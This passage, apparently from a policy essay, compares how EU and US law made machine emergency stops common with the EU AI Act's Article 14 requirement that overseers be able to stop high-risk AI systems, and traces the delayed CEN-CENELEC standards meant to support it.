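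After the 1989 directive, a German manufacturer needed a reason to leave out an emergency stop, rather than a reason to fit one. This is the clearest change that EU law made, and it probably put stops on many smaller machines that would otherwise have lacked them. The change may have been larger in countries with rules like Britain's, where the general duty concerned the workroom and not the machine.

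The claim that the EU standard created the design is much weaker. The familiar button existed before the standard, so EN 418 could at most make one existing design the reference for all of Europe. That still matters, because a machine builder in a country without a German-style tradition now had a European text to follow.

### Old machines and the people who buy new ones

A law on new products does not cover a lathe installed in 1970. The Council covered machines already in use in a separate directive, 89/655/EEC, adopted on 30 November 1989, five months after the machinery directive. The current version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), requires employers to ensure that machines have an emergency stop "where appropriate", depending on the machine's hazards and its normal stopping time.

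Employers had until the end of 1996 to bring machines already in use at the end of 1992 up to these minimum requirements. Under the directive, the minimum does not necessarily call for the same measures as the rules for new machines, which helps explain why some old machines still lack an emergency stop. The directive provides no presumption of conformity and has no harmonised standards to support it.

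National governments turned this short clause into different rules. Norway requires an emergency stop "where necessary", according to Arbeidstilsynet's *Section 10-10. Emergency stop*. Germany's current ordinance requires one on all powered work equipment unless a stop would not reduce the danger, in which case the employer must make the machine safe in another way. Austrian law also specifies the button's design, which must be latching, mushroom-shaped and red on yellow, according to *§ 46 AM-VO Not-Halt-Befehlsgeräte* on the Austrian legal website JUSLINE.

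The Austrian rule makes it harder to give the presumption most of the credit. It is the kind of detailed rule that the New Approach removed from product law, and it should produce the same button, which casts doubt on the need for a presumption. But the rule's content probably comes from the standards, so it is also evidence that a shared design had influence.

Employers can meet such duties cheaply because somebody else has done the engineering. BG RCI notes that they can buy a simple emergency stop circuit as a finished unit in its own housing and add it to an old machine. Even very old machines can be refitted. VBG describes a rail-bending machine from 1923 whose owner installed an electric drive in the 1970s and later added two control panels to meet the employer rules on controls.

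The employers' directive also affects new machines, because employers may buy only equipment that complies with the applicable EU product laws. A factory manager who accepts a new packaging line without emergency stops therefore takes a legal risk, as does the manufacturer. BG RCI advises companies to check for missing stops before they first use a machine and says the manufacturer must add them. In Europe, the law created part of buyers' demand for emergency stops, so that demand is not a fully separate explanation for their spread.

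The influence of insurers is also hard to separate from that of the law. Germany's statutory accident insurers wrote VBG 5 and still publish the advice that companies follow. Where an insurer can make binding rules, its pressure is a form of regulation, and Germany had this kind of regulation before the EU introduced its own.

The timing makes these causes even harder to separate. The machinery directive became compulsory for new machines on 1 January 1995, and the deadline for old ones passed two years later. Comparing counts of emergency stops from 1990 and 2000 would show the combined effect of both directives, plus any change that national rules and ordinary investment in newer machines would have brought anyway.

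### The United States, without a presumption

American factories use emergency stops too. *Machine Safety*, a column in the trade magazine *Control Engineering*, calls the device "universal (and global)" and defines it as a red button on a yellow background. This is an engineer's impression rather than a count, but the American rules would make little sense if the device were rare.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not require every machine to have an emergency stop. J. J. Keller, an American company that sells compliance services, lists a few OSHA standards that mention the device, including those for rubber mills, mechanical power presses and paper mills. When a consultant asked whether a stop had to be a mushroom-shaped button, OSHA (1999) replied that, with a few exceptions, it neither required nor prohibited particular designs and judged each case separately.

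American law is, however, more specific than EU law about colour. An OSHA regulation requires marked emergency stop buttons to be red (J. J. Keller, 2024), whereas EU machinery law leaves the colour to the standard. The yellow background comes from private standards, mainly NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machines. Another is ANSI B11.19, part of a family of machine safety standards that carry the name of the American National Standards Institute.

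OSHA can give these voluntary standards some legal force through the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. In March 2007 it cited an employer whose machine had no emergency stop at the operator's control station. OSHA said one acceptable remedy was to make the machine's stop functions conform to NFPA 79. In April 2010 it cited another employer because some of its emergency stops were hard to reach or identify, had shrouds around the buttons and lacked a yellow background. It again pointed to NFPA 79 and to ANSI standards.

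So a standard in the United States serves partly as evidence after something has gone wrong. If an employer ignores NFPA 79, OSHA can use the standard to show what the employer should have done. This has some of the effect of a presumption of conformity, because the standard design is again the easiest to defend. An employer may also avoid a penalty for departing from an OSHA guarding rule if its own method protects workers equally well.

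The protection is much less certain in the United States than in Europe. OSHA (2005) told a British manufacturer that guards built to European standards might well satisfy American law, but that an employer could be sure of complying only by following OSHA's own standards. OSHA (2003) explained in another letter that it had no independent authority to enforce international standards. An American buyer who orders a machine built to ISO 13850 therefore has a good argument that it complies, but when a European manufacturer follows the cited edition, the authorities have to prove that something is wrong.

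The pressure also reaches manufacturers indirectly, since the American duties fall on employers. *Stop Control Pushbutton Guarding*, a thread on an electrical forum, describes a plant where workers kept hitting a stop button by accident as they took cartons off a line. An engineer wanted to fit a guarded or flush button, but the plant's safety department objected, quoting clauses of NFPA 79 and ANSI B11.19 that require a protruding button within easy reach. This is only one anecdote, but the voluntary standards limited the design without a regulator having to be involved.

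The comparison suggests that the presumption played a fairly small part in making emergency stops common and easy to recognise. A country can achieve both with a general safety duty, a few specific rules, and standards that employers take seriously. In Europe, too, the legal duty and the agreed design probably contributed more than the presumption.

There are two reasons not to take this argument further. First, the American market was never isolated from the European one. The British manufacturer that wrote to OSHA was fitting its machines with interlocked safety fences to European standards, even though some American customers told it that OSHA did not require them. Stop buttons are traded across the Atlantic just as easily. Torzillo and Scott, in *Emergency Stop Switches*, a manufacturer's guide hosted by an American distributor, refer buyers to the European version of the international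 standard for such devices. If European rules changed what component makers sell everywhere, some American stop buttons result from the EU mechanism and are not evidence against it.

The other reason is that the presumption was meant to remove trade barriers between countries, a problem the United States did not have to the same degree. Without the presumption, manufacturers might still have fitted a red button everywhere but faced different requirements for its position, collar or wiring in each country. The presumption may therefore have done more to keep the design uniform across borders and save manufacturers money than to increase the number of stops.

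The fourth step, ready-made supply, has the same ambiguity. *Engineered for compliance with ISO 13850* advertises IDEC's buttons by explaining how they meet the standard, so the standard clearly helps to sell them. But component makers did not need a European product standard to start, since the latching red button had existed since 1974 and DIN (2017) dates the first European edition of the product standard for such devices to 1997. A common specification probably made production runs longer and buttons cheaper, though there seems to be no price series showing by how much.

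### Presence, appearance and reliability

The EU mechanism contributes differently to whether machines have emergency stops, whether those stops look and behave alike, and whether they work when needed.

Machines have emergency stops mostly because of legal duties, since a standard on how to build a stop does not require anyone to fit one. The machinery directive is mostly responsible for the stops on new machines, especially small ones, and the employers' directive for those on old machines.

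A historian could test this, at least in Germany, though no one seems to have done so. In 1993 and 1994, a manufacturer there could build a machine to either VBG 5 or the machinery directive. Comparing surviving machines of the same type from those years would show whether the directive's stricter default led manufacturers to fit emergency stops to machines that the older rule would have left without them. The comparison would be imperfect because manufacturers chose which rules to follow and owners have since refitted many machines. It also would not show the presumption's separate effect.

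Standards matter more for *appearance and behaviour*, which are most uniform where the standards' wording is firm. EN ISO 13850 requires the button to be red ("shall") but only recommends that it carry no text ("should"). According to In Compliance, a trade magazine, many manufacturers still put a yellow plate with the words "EMERGENCY STOP" behind the button. According to a German handbook from VDE Verlag, manufacturers very often wrongly use the German term for switching off the electricity instead of the one for an emergency stop, and sometimes print both terms in the wrong language. The American case from 2010 fits this pattern, because the missing yellow background was the part of the colour scheme that no OSHA regulation required.

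This is suggestive, but firm wording in a standard may only record what everyone already does. Latching is a better sign of European influence, because ISO's 2006 edition moved towards what EU law had implied since 1989. German buttons latched in 1974, so the idea may have passed from German practice into EU law and then into the international standard, but the dates alone cannot prove this.

*Reliability* is where EN ISO 13850 adds most to the law, and where there is least evidence about results. Neither the machinery directive nor VBG's summary of the older German rule gives a failure rate, whereas the current standard requires performance level c. That requirement should have improved the controls behind the button, but no public data seem to show how often emergency stops fail in use or how that rate has changed since the 1980s.

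Manufacturers' figures do not fill the gap. Torzillo and Scott say that industry standards require a button to last 6,050 operations, and that buttons generally exceed 250,000 in real life. At 50 presses a year, a button would take 121 years to reach even the lower figure. But Torzillo and Scott are describing a product their company sells, and the button is only one part of the emergency stop.

Much of an emergency stop's reliability depends on what happens after the sale, which a product standard doesn't control. In 1998, BIA-Info reminded companies not to block access to emergency stops or cover them up. OSHA has no rule on testing the devices, according to J. J. Keller, but has cited employers whose stop buttons did not work as intended. In Germany, employers are responsible for the yearly test that BG RCI calls for. If German stops turned out to be more reliable than American ones, inspection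 might therefore explain the difference as well as the standard does.

Accident figures would not settle the question either, because guards and other safeguards improved over the same years under the same laws. The preface to the VDE Verlag handbook says that every machine must be safe without an emergency stop, and adds that even standards writers often misunderstand why they require one.

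## What the AI Act says about stopping

The AI Act's rule on stopping an AI system is in Article 14, on human oversight. It is 35 words long, compared with about 200 for the emergency stop in machinery law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU left this article unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

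Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applications and emails rejections to the weakest candidates. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The software company is the *provider*, and an employer that uses the system is the *deployer*.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a tool that suggests a shortlist to a recruiter needs less oversight than one that rejects applicants by itself.

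The article then lists what the overseer, the person whom the deployer puts in charge, must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

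Much of this list is about noticing that something is wrong. Anyone nearby can see a sleeve caught in a lathe, but finding out that a system is marking down older applicants requires comparing its results across age groups. An AI stop button is therefore of little use without good monitoring. It is also only for the overseer, so a rejected applicant cannot use it the way a visitor can pull the stop cord on a conveyor.

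All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Machinery law lists exemptions from its emergency stop rule and gives a test, but the AI Act does not say when a provider may leave out a stop. The phrase might affect only the form of the stop, so that a simple system could have a simple one, or it might let a provider omit a stop that would add nothing. The second reading makes more sense for a tool that ranks a batch of applications in a few seconds, because nothing is left running afterwards, but it would be hard to defend for a system that sends rejections all night.

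The word "or" between "intervene" and "interrupt" is also a problem because, read literally, it lets a provider offer a way to correct individual decisions but no way to halt the system. The overseer would then have to correct errors as fast as a faulty system made them, which is hardly effective oversight. A court would probably take that into account, but none has ruled on the point because the duty does not apply yet.

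The Act does not define "safe state" either. Halting the recruitment system is probably safe, but shutting down an AI system that controls the pumps in a water network, also a high-risk use, could leave a town without water unless staff or simpler controls take over. Halting also does not undo what a system has already done. If the recruitment system has sent 300 wrong rejections, the overseer needs the power to reverse them, much as a person trapped between rollers may need the rollers to open as well as stop.

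Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so an inspector could check compliance by counting the confirmations. There are exceptions for police and border authorities.

### What the provider and the deployer each do

A lathe manufacturer has to fit the emergency stop itself, but an AI provider may build oversight measures into its system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider in the example might build in a pause button and tell the employer to check a sample of rejections every day. The instructions for use must describe these measures.

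A "similar procedure" could also be a step the deployer takes outside the system, such as cutting off its access to the mail server. This might be more reliable than a button, since it does not depend on the faulty software. But the provider would have to identify the procedure before selling the system and make sure the overseer could carry it out.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to stop the system probably lacks the necessary authority. Otherwise, the deployer is free to organise its staff as it likes.

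The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. One wrong rejection would probably require only a correction, while a pattern of rejecting older applicants should lead to suspension. The deployer must give this information "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline for the suspension and does not say when use may resume.

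An employer can suspend use without a stop button by telling staff to close the program. Banks can meet the monitoring obligation by following the governance rules in financial law, but it is unclear whether this replaces the duty to suspend, which is in the same paragraph of the Act.

The clearest deadline for stopping applies to police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect. They normally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the data.

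After the sale, a provider must also immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. Unlike a lathe manufacturer, a provider that runs the software on its own servers could halt it for every customer at once.

### The two laws compared

The table compares Article 14 with the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. The row on priority also uses the regulation's rules on normal stops and operating modes.

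| Point | Emergency stop on a machine | Stop on a high-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Default and exceptions | Required, with two listed exemptions | Required "as appropriate and proportionate", with no listed exemptions |
| Device | Clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible | A "stop" button or similar procedure, with no rule on appearance or position |
| Speed | As quick as possible without additional risks | No rule, but the system must halt in a safe state |
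| Priority | Stop controls outrank start controls, and no operating mode overrides the emergency stop | The overseer can override outputs, but there is no rule on competing commands |
| Latching | The stop command holds until someone deliberately resets it | No rule |
| Restart | A reset permits a restart but must not cause one | No rule |
| Availability | At all times, in every operating mode | Effective oversight throughout use, but no rule on the stop itself |
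| Other safeguards | A backup, never a substitute | Aimed especially at risks that remain after other measures, with no express ban on substitution |

The lack of rules on latching and restarting matters for software because many computer systems automatically restart a stopped program. The recruitment system could then resume sending rejections while the employer was still looking for the fault. An authority could argue that the system had never really stopped, but unlike a machine inspector, it would have no clause on restarting to cite.

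The AI Act's lack of a rule on how quickly a system must stop could matter just as much. Suppose the system sends 10 rejections a minute in batches of 500 and stops only at the end of a batch. An overseer who pressed the button at the start of a batch would have to wait 50 minutes. A machine that finished its cycle when it could safely have stopped sooner would break machinery law, but under Article 14 the authority would have to show that the delay made oversight ineffective or the halt unsafe.

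The general oversight goal probably matters more for when a stop must be available. People must be able to oversee the system throughout its use, so a stop that worked only during office hours would not meet that goal if the system also ran at night.

Neither the AI Act nor machinery law sets a failure rate for the stop. Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as an option. EN ISO 13850 sets the missing requirement for machines. The writers of the AI standards have more to add, because machinery law itself settles latching, restart and availability, which the AI Act leaves open.

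The AI Act sets more requirements concerning the overseer than machinery law does. Machinery law does not require anyone to train the person who presses an emergency stop, and it should not, since that person may be a passer-by. Machinery law also has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to guard against automation bias.

### Which systems the duty covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. AI that is part of a regulated product, or is itself one, is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A component that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

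A provider cannot avoid the duty just by having a person approve every output, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox draws this conclusion from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to publish others on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

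The draft may also treat general chatbots and AI agents as high-risk. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, such a system counts as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. An agent for office work might then need a stop that meets Article 14 because its documentation did not rule out screening job applicants. Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules.

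An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a recruitment system becomes its provider and must ensure that the person overseeing it can stop it. The original provider must help by providing information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

Article 14 does not cover *general-purpose AI models* as such. These are models, such as large language models, that companies can build into many different systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates them by their capabilities. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it, but this does not give users a control over the model.

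A code of practice gives more detail on these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one of the code's commitments, which requires a provider to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks its systemic risks, and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should make it clearer who in the company is responsible for acting when a model becomes dangerous.

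The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, says that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although providers may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment.

If the recruitment system runs on another company's model, the system's provider must also agree in writing with that company on the technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If stopping the system depends on that company, the contract should therefore cover how it is stopped.

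### When the duty starts

From 2 December 2027, Article 14 and the deployer's duties will apply to the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by one year because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

The Act will not apply to a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union explains that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment system in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting Article 14. A lathe manufacturer cannot do the same under the new machinery law, because each lathe must reach the market before the law changes to avoid the new rules.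 Frequent software updates may shorten the AI Act exemption in practice, but only if they change the design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Machines with an AI safety component

The amendment took machines out of most of the AI Act. An annex to the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in Section A products must meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, only the classification rule and a few other provisions apply, which do not include Articles 14 and 26. The amendment's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, removes the machinery entry from Section A and adds the 2023 Machinery Regulation to Section B.

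Machinery law therefore governs the stop on a machine with an AI safety component. The 2006 directive applies until 20 January 2027, and the 2023 regulation applies after that. The regulation's emergency stop rules apply whether or not the machine uses AI. The Commission must also add requirements to the regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including Article 14, through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft.

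EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the change should spare manufacturers from assessing the AI separately under each law. An explanatory memorandum from the Northern Ireland Assembly says that the new requirements will cover only AI that performs a safety function or could endanger people if it fails. They would not normally cover an AI feature that only helps a lathe use less electricity.

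Eleven other product laws, including those on lifts and medical devices, stay in Section A, so Article 14 will apply directly to the high-risk AI they cover. Even there, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, if the product law already protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

Stopping the AI on a machine does not necessarily stop the machine. Suppose a packaging robot slows down when its AI camera system detects people. If someone halts only the camera system, the robot could keep moving at full speed without that protection. Machinery law already requires a protective device to either remain fully effective or give a stop command, so halting the camera system would have to stop the robot. A stopped robot is a much more concrete safe state than anything in Article 14.

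The 2023 regulation adds rules for control systems whose behaviour evolves by itself. These systems must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Autonomous mobile machines that need a remote supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive.

The delegated acts must reflect a list of AI Act provisions, and the largest omission from that list is Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. The acts therefore need not require a factory to suspend use of an AI component it suspects is dangerous, or to train the person who oversees it. Employers' general safety duties may cover much of this, but they are less specific about AI.

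In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani object that safeguards for workers will be legally uncertain until the delegated acts apply. In the meantime, manufacturers can claim a presumption of conformity under machinery law by following cited AI Act standards. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Their objection holds for the wider oversight duties but not for the emergency stop, which machinery law requires throughout.

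Their example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no warning or record to explain why. The driver would still have the ordinary brake that machinery law requires. From January 2027, safety software in control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. But the record is only for manufacturers to prove conformity to national authorities, so the regulation gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see it.

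## Getting the AI standards requested, written and cited

From December 2027, a company that launches a new recruitment system will have to design it so that an overseer can stop it. A cited standard on human oversight would show the company what counts as an adequate stop, but there isn't one yet. By early December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited only one standard under the AI Act, which covers how providers organise their work.

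The procedure is the same as for machinery, but the drafters had much less experience to draw on. Engineers had been fitting emergency stops for decades before CEN wrote EN 418, while nobody has a comparable history of stopping recruitment software.

### Two requests

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission issued its first request, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act came into force. This early start gave the drafters more time, but they spent much of it working towards a law that Parliament and the governments were still negotiating. Their deadline was 30 April 2025, and in September 2024 they reported significant delays.

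*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC number it M/613 and treat it as an amendment. It expires on 28 February 2027.

The new request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. In its two sentences on human oversight, the Commission asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14", so the drafters cannot leave out the stop. But it does not ask them to specify how quickly a system must halt, whether the halt must last until someone resets it, or what may restart it. Article 14 leaves these points open too.

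The request covers accuracy in much more detail. The Commission defines the term and wants providers to select, declare and measure suitable levels. The request also cites a section for specific rules on sector-specific standards for human oversight, but that section contains none, which looks like an editing slip.

Some of the general conditions are more useful for designing a stop. For example, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. A clause requiring providers to declare a maximum halting time and test it would fit this condition well, unlike one requiring systems to halt "promptly".

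The standards must also suit systems as different as a recruitment tool and the controls of a water network, so the Commission asks for at least a range of technical solutions that each provider can choose from. This is closer to a type-B machinery standard than to a type-C one. The request allows sector-specific standards but does not order any for recruitment, so the software company can't expect rules as specific as those on where a robot manufacturer must put each stop.

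The Commission told the drafters to use international standards only where these are compatible with the AI Act. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, and rejected it as a basis for the presumption of conformity, partly because it defines risk differently from the Act, which is concerned with harm to people and the public interest. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own text, whereas CEN had been able to adopt ISO 13850 for machinery.

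### How JTC 21 fell behind

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and draft standards in working groups. Working Group 2 handles quality and risk management, while human oversight was assigned to Working Group 4. European Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. Seven were registered as observers when the Commission described this arrangement in February 2026.

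Outside consultants check machinery standards against the law, but the Commission decided to use its own staff for AI standards, working from the consultants' checklist. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The first deadline was only two months away, and such faults take more than light editing to correct.

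Under the checklist, requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. This rule suits machines better than AI. Anyone can press a stop button, but human oversight of AI depends partly on the overseer's training and authority, which the AI Act makes the deployer's responsibility. A standard that passes the checklist can therefore specify what the system lets an overseer do, but it can do little to ensure that the overseer has the necessary training and authority.

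By November 2025 the second deadline had also passed, and only one of the standards JTC 21 was writing for the request, the one on quality management, had gone to public enquiry. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for the committee, reported that even working drafts on data quality and bias were not due until December.

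The boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work had already stepped in. On 30 September they postponed new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted two exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
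- If a draft got a positive vote at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote.

Some JTC 21 experts objected. The ETUC newsletter does not give their reasons, but one likely reason is that working groups that had spent years on a text would now mostly comment on other people's changes. According to the newsletter, the committee's chair drew up a plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

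Skipping the formal vote is more serious. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that if CEN and CENELEC skip this vote, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a national body points out during the enquiry that a draft lets a halted system restart by itself. If enough other members vote in favour, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with that gap, and providers could keep using it until a new edition appeared.

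CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the stakeholder organisations first, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. These points are reasonable, and the late standards were a problem for providers. But an enquiry protects the public much less if the drafters can delay acting on the comments it receives.

### The first cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to complete the process. Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a formal vote closed on 11 June, so this standard apparently did not use the shortcut. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation, by Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274,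 to 14 October.

The standard came out ten months after the second deadline and a little over three years after the first request. The Commission then took about three months to cite it. The second deadline was probably unrealistic from the start.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. Machinery standards must not make conformity depend on a company's management system, but the AI Act makes such a system a legal duty for these providers.

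EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act's requirement on stopping. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard also addresses human oversight, but the annex that links it to the Act has no entry for Article 14. The recruitment company could follow a careful procedure for designing, reviewing and testing its stop, and still approve one that takes 50 minutes to work because the system finishes its batch of rejections first. Its records of this methodical work would not be evidence that the stop was good enough.

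### The standards still to come

JTC 21 has produced a good deal else. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published standards and 35 under development. But its list of the main published documents consists mostly of technical reports, along with a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. The standards that would support the Act's requirements for the systems themselves are less advanced:

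| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Public enquiry on a draft of May 2026 |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | Working drafts expected in December 2025 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Draft issued in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | In the same draft as logging in November 2025, but no longer in its title by July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | 15 | In drafting in November 2025 |
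| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Draft issued in July 2026 |

"prEN" marks a draft European standard. The Slovenian edition of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) calls Part 1 "Logging", but eight months earlier the agreed scope of Part 1 also included transparency and human oversight. So the drafters seem to have moved human oversight to a separate text, which may need its own enquiry.

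EN 18286 took just under a year from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about May 2027, half a year before the duties for recruitment systems begin. This would leave providers little time to change their designs, although skipping the formal vote could save a few months. A standard whose enquiry opened after December 2026 would be cited after those duties begin, unless CEN and CENELEC skipped the vote or the Commission reviewed the standard faster.

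The request expires in February 2027, probably before most of these standards are finished. The Commission extended the work once by issuing a new request and would presumably do so again.

### What a provider gains from a citation

Article 40 of the AI Act creates a presumption of conformity like the one in machinery law. The European Commission confirms that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

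In its 2025 request, the Commission summarised Article 40 as giving a presumption of conformity for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. On that summary, it is unclear how far EN 18286 can shift the burden of proof even on quality management, because Article 17, which covers it, is not on the list. A cited standard on human oversight would not raise this doubt, because human oversight falls under Article 14.

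Suppose an authority thinks the recruitment company's stop is too slow. If the company had followed a cited oversight standard, the authority would have to prove that the stop breached Article 14. At present the company has no such standard to follow, so it would have to defend the design by arguing from 35 words of law. It could use a draft standard as evidence of good practice, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

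Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those for recruitment, do their own assessments whether or not standards exist. The company therefore does not have to hire an outside examiner just because standards are missing.

Biometric systems are the exception. Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that picks out banned supporters in a football crowd. The company may choose to assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's requirements. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied the standards only in part, or if common specifications exist and it has not used them. Only a quality management standard has been cited so far, so the company would have to use a notified body today. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance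 authority acts as the notified body.

A provider of biometric AI that departs from a standard on one point can lose the right to assess its own product, as can a manufacturer of higher-risk machinery. But the AI Act's treatment of restrictions is less strict than the machinery rules. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the biometric provider needs an outside assessment only on the restricted part.

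### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications only as a fallback, when two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, delivered standards that do not comply with it, or not dealt adequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard on the requirement in question, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period.

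Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it has to repeal the overlapping specifications.

The deadline for the human oversight standard passed in August 2025, and the standard has still not been cited. The open question is whether a citation is likely within a "reasonable period", which the Act does not define. While JTC 21 keeps producing drafts, the Commission can plausibly say that it is. If the standard had not reached its enquiry by the spring of 2027, that position would be much harder to defend, because providers would have only months left.

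In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and it might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. Guidance could help the recruitment company design a sensible stop, but unlike common specifications, it would not shift the burden of proof. To write common specifications, the Commission's staff would first have to settle the same technical questions that have delayed JTC 21.

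### The dispute over who should decide

Critics were questioning this arrangement before the first request. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights. In recruitment, for example, someone has to decide how much more often a system may wrongly reject older applicants than younger ones. Experts can measure the gap, but deciding how large a gap is acceptable is a political and moral choice of a kind that rarely arises with an emergency stop button.

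In its 2025 request, the Commission partly responded to this concern by telling CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. Under Article 41, it can also cite inadequate treatment of fundamental rights as a ground for adopting common specifications, but neither measure changes who initially makes the choice.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, took a more procedural line. In July 2025 it complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It relied on the James Elliott judgment, which made cited standards part of EU law, and on the Court of Justice's 2024 judgment that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The group concluded that the drafting should be open as well. It said that a few large companies dominated the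 work, and it asked the Commission to ensure four things:

- publication of the experts' affiliations
- disclosure of consultants' interests and clients
- publication of minutes and working documents
- a better balance of interests in the committee

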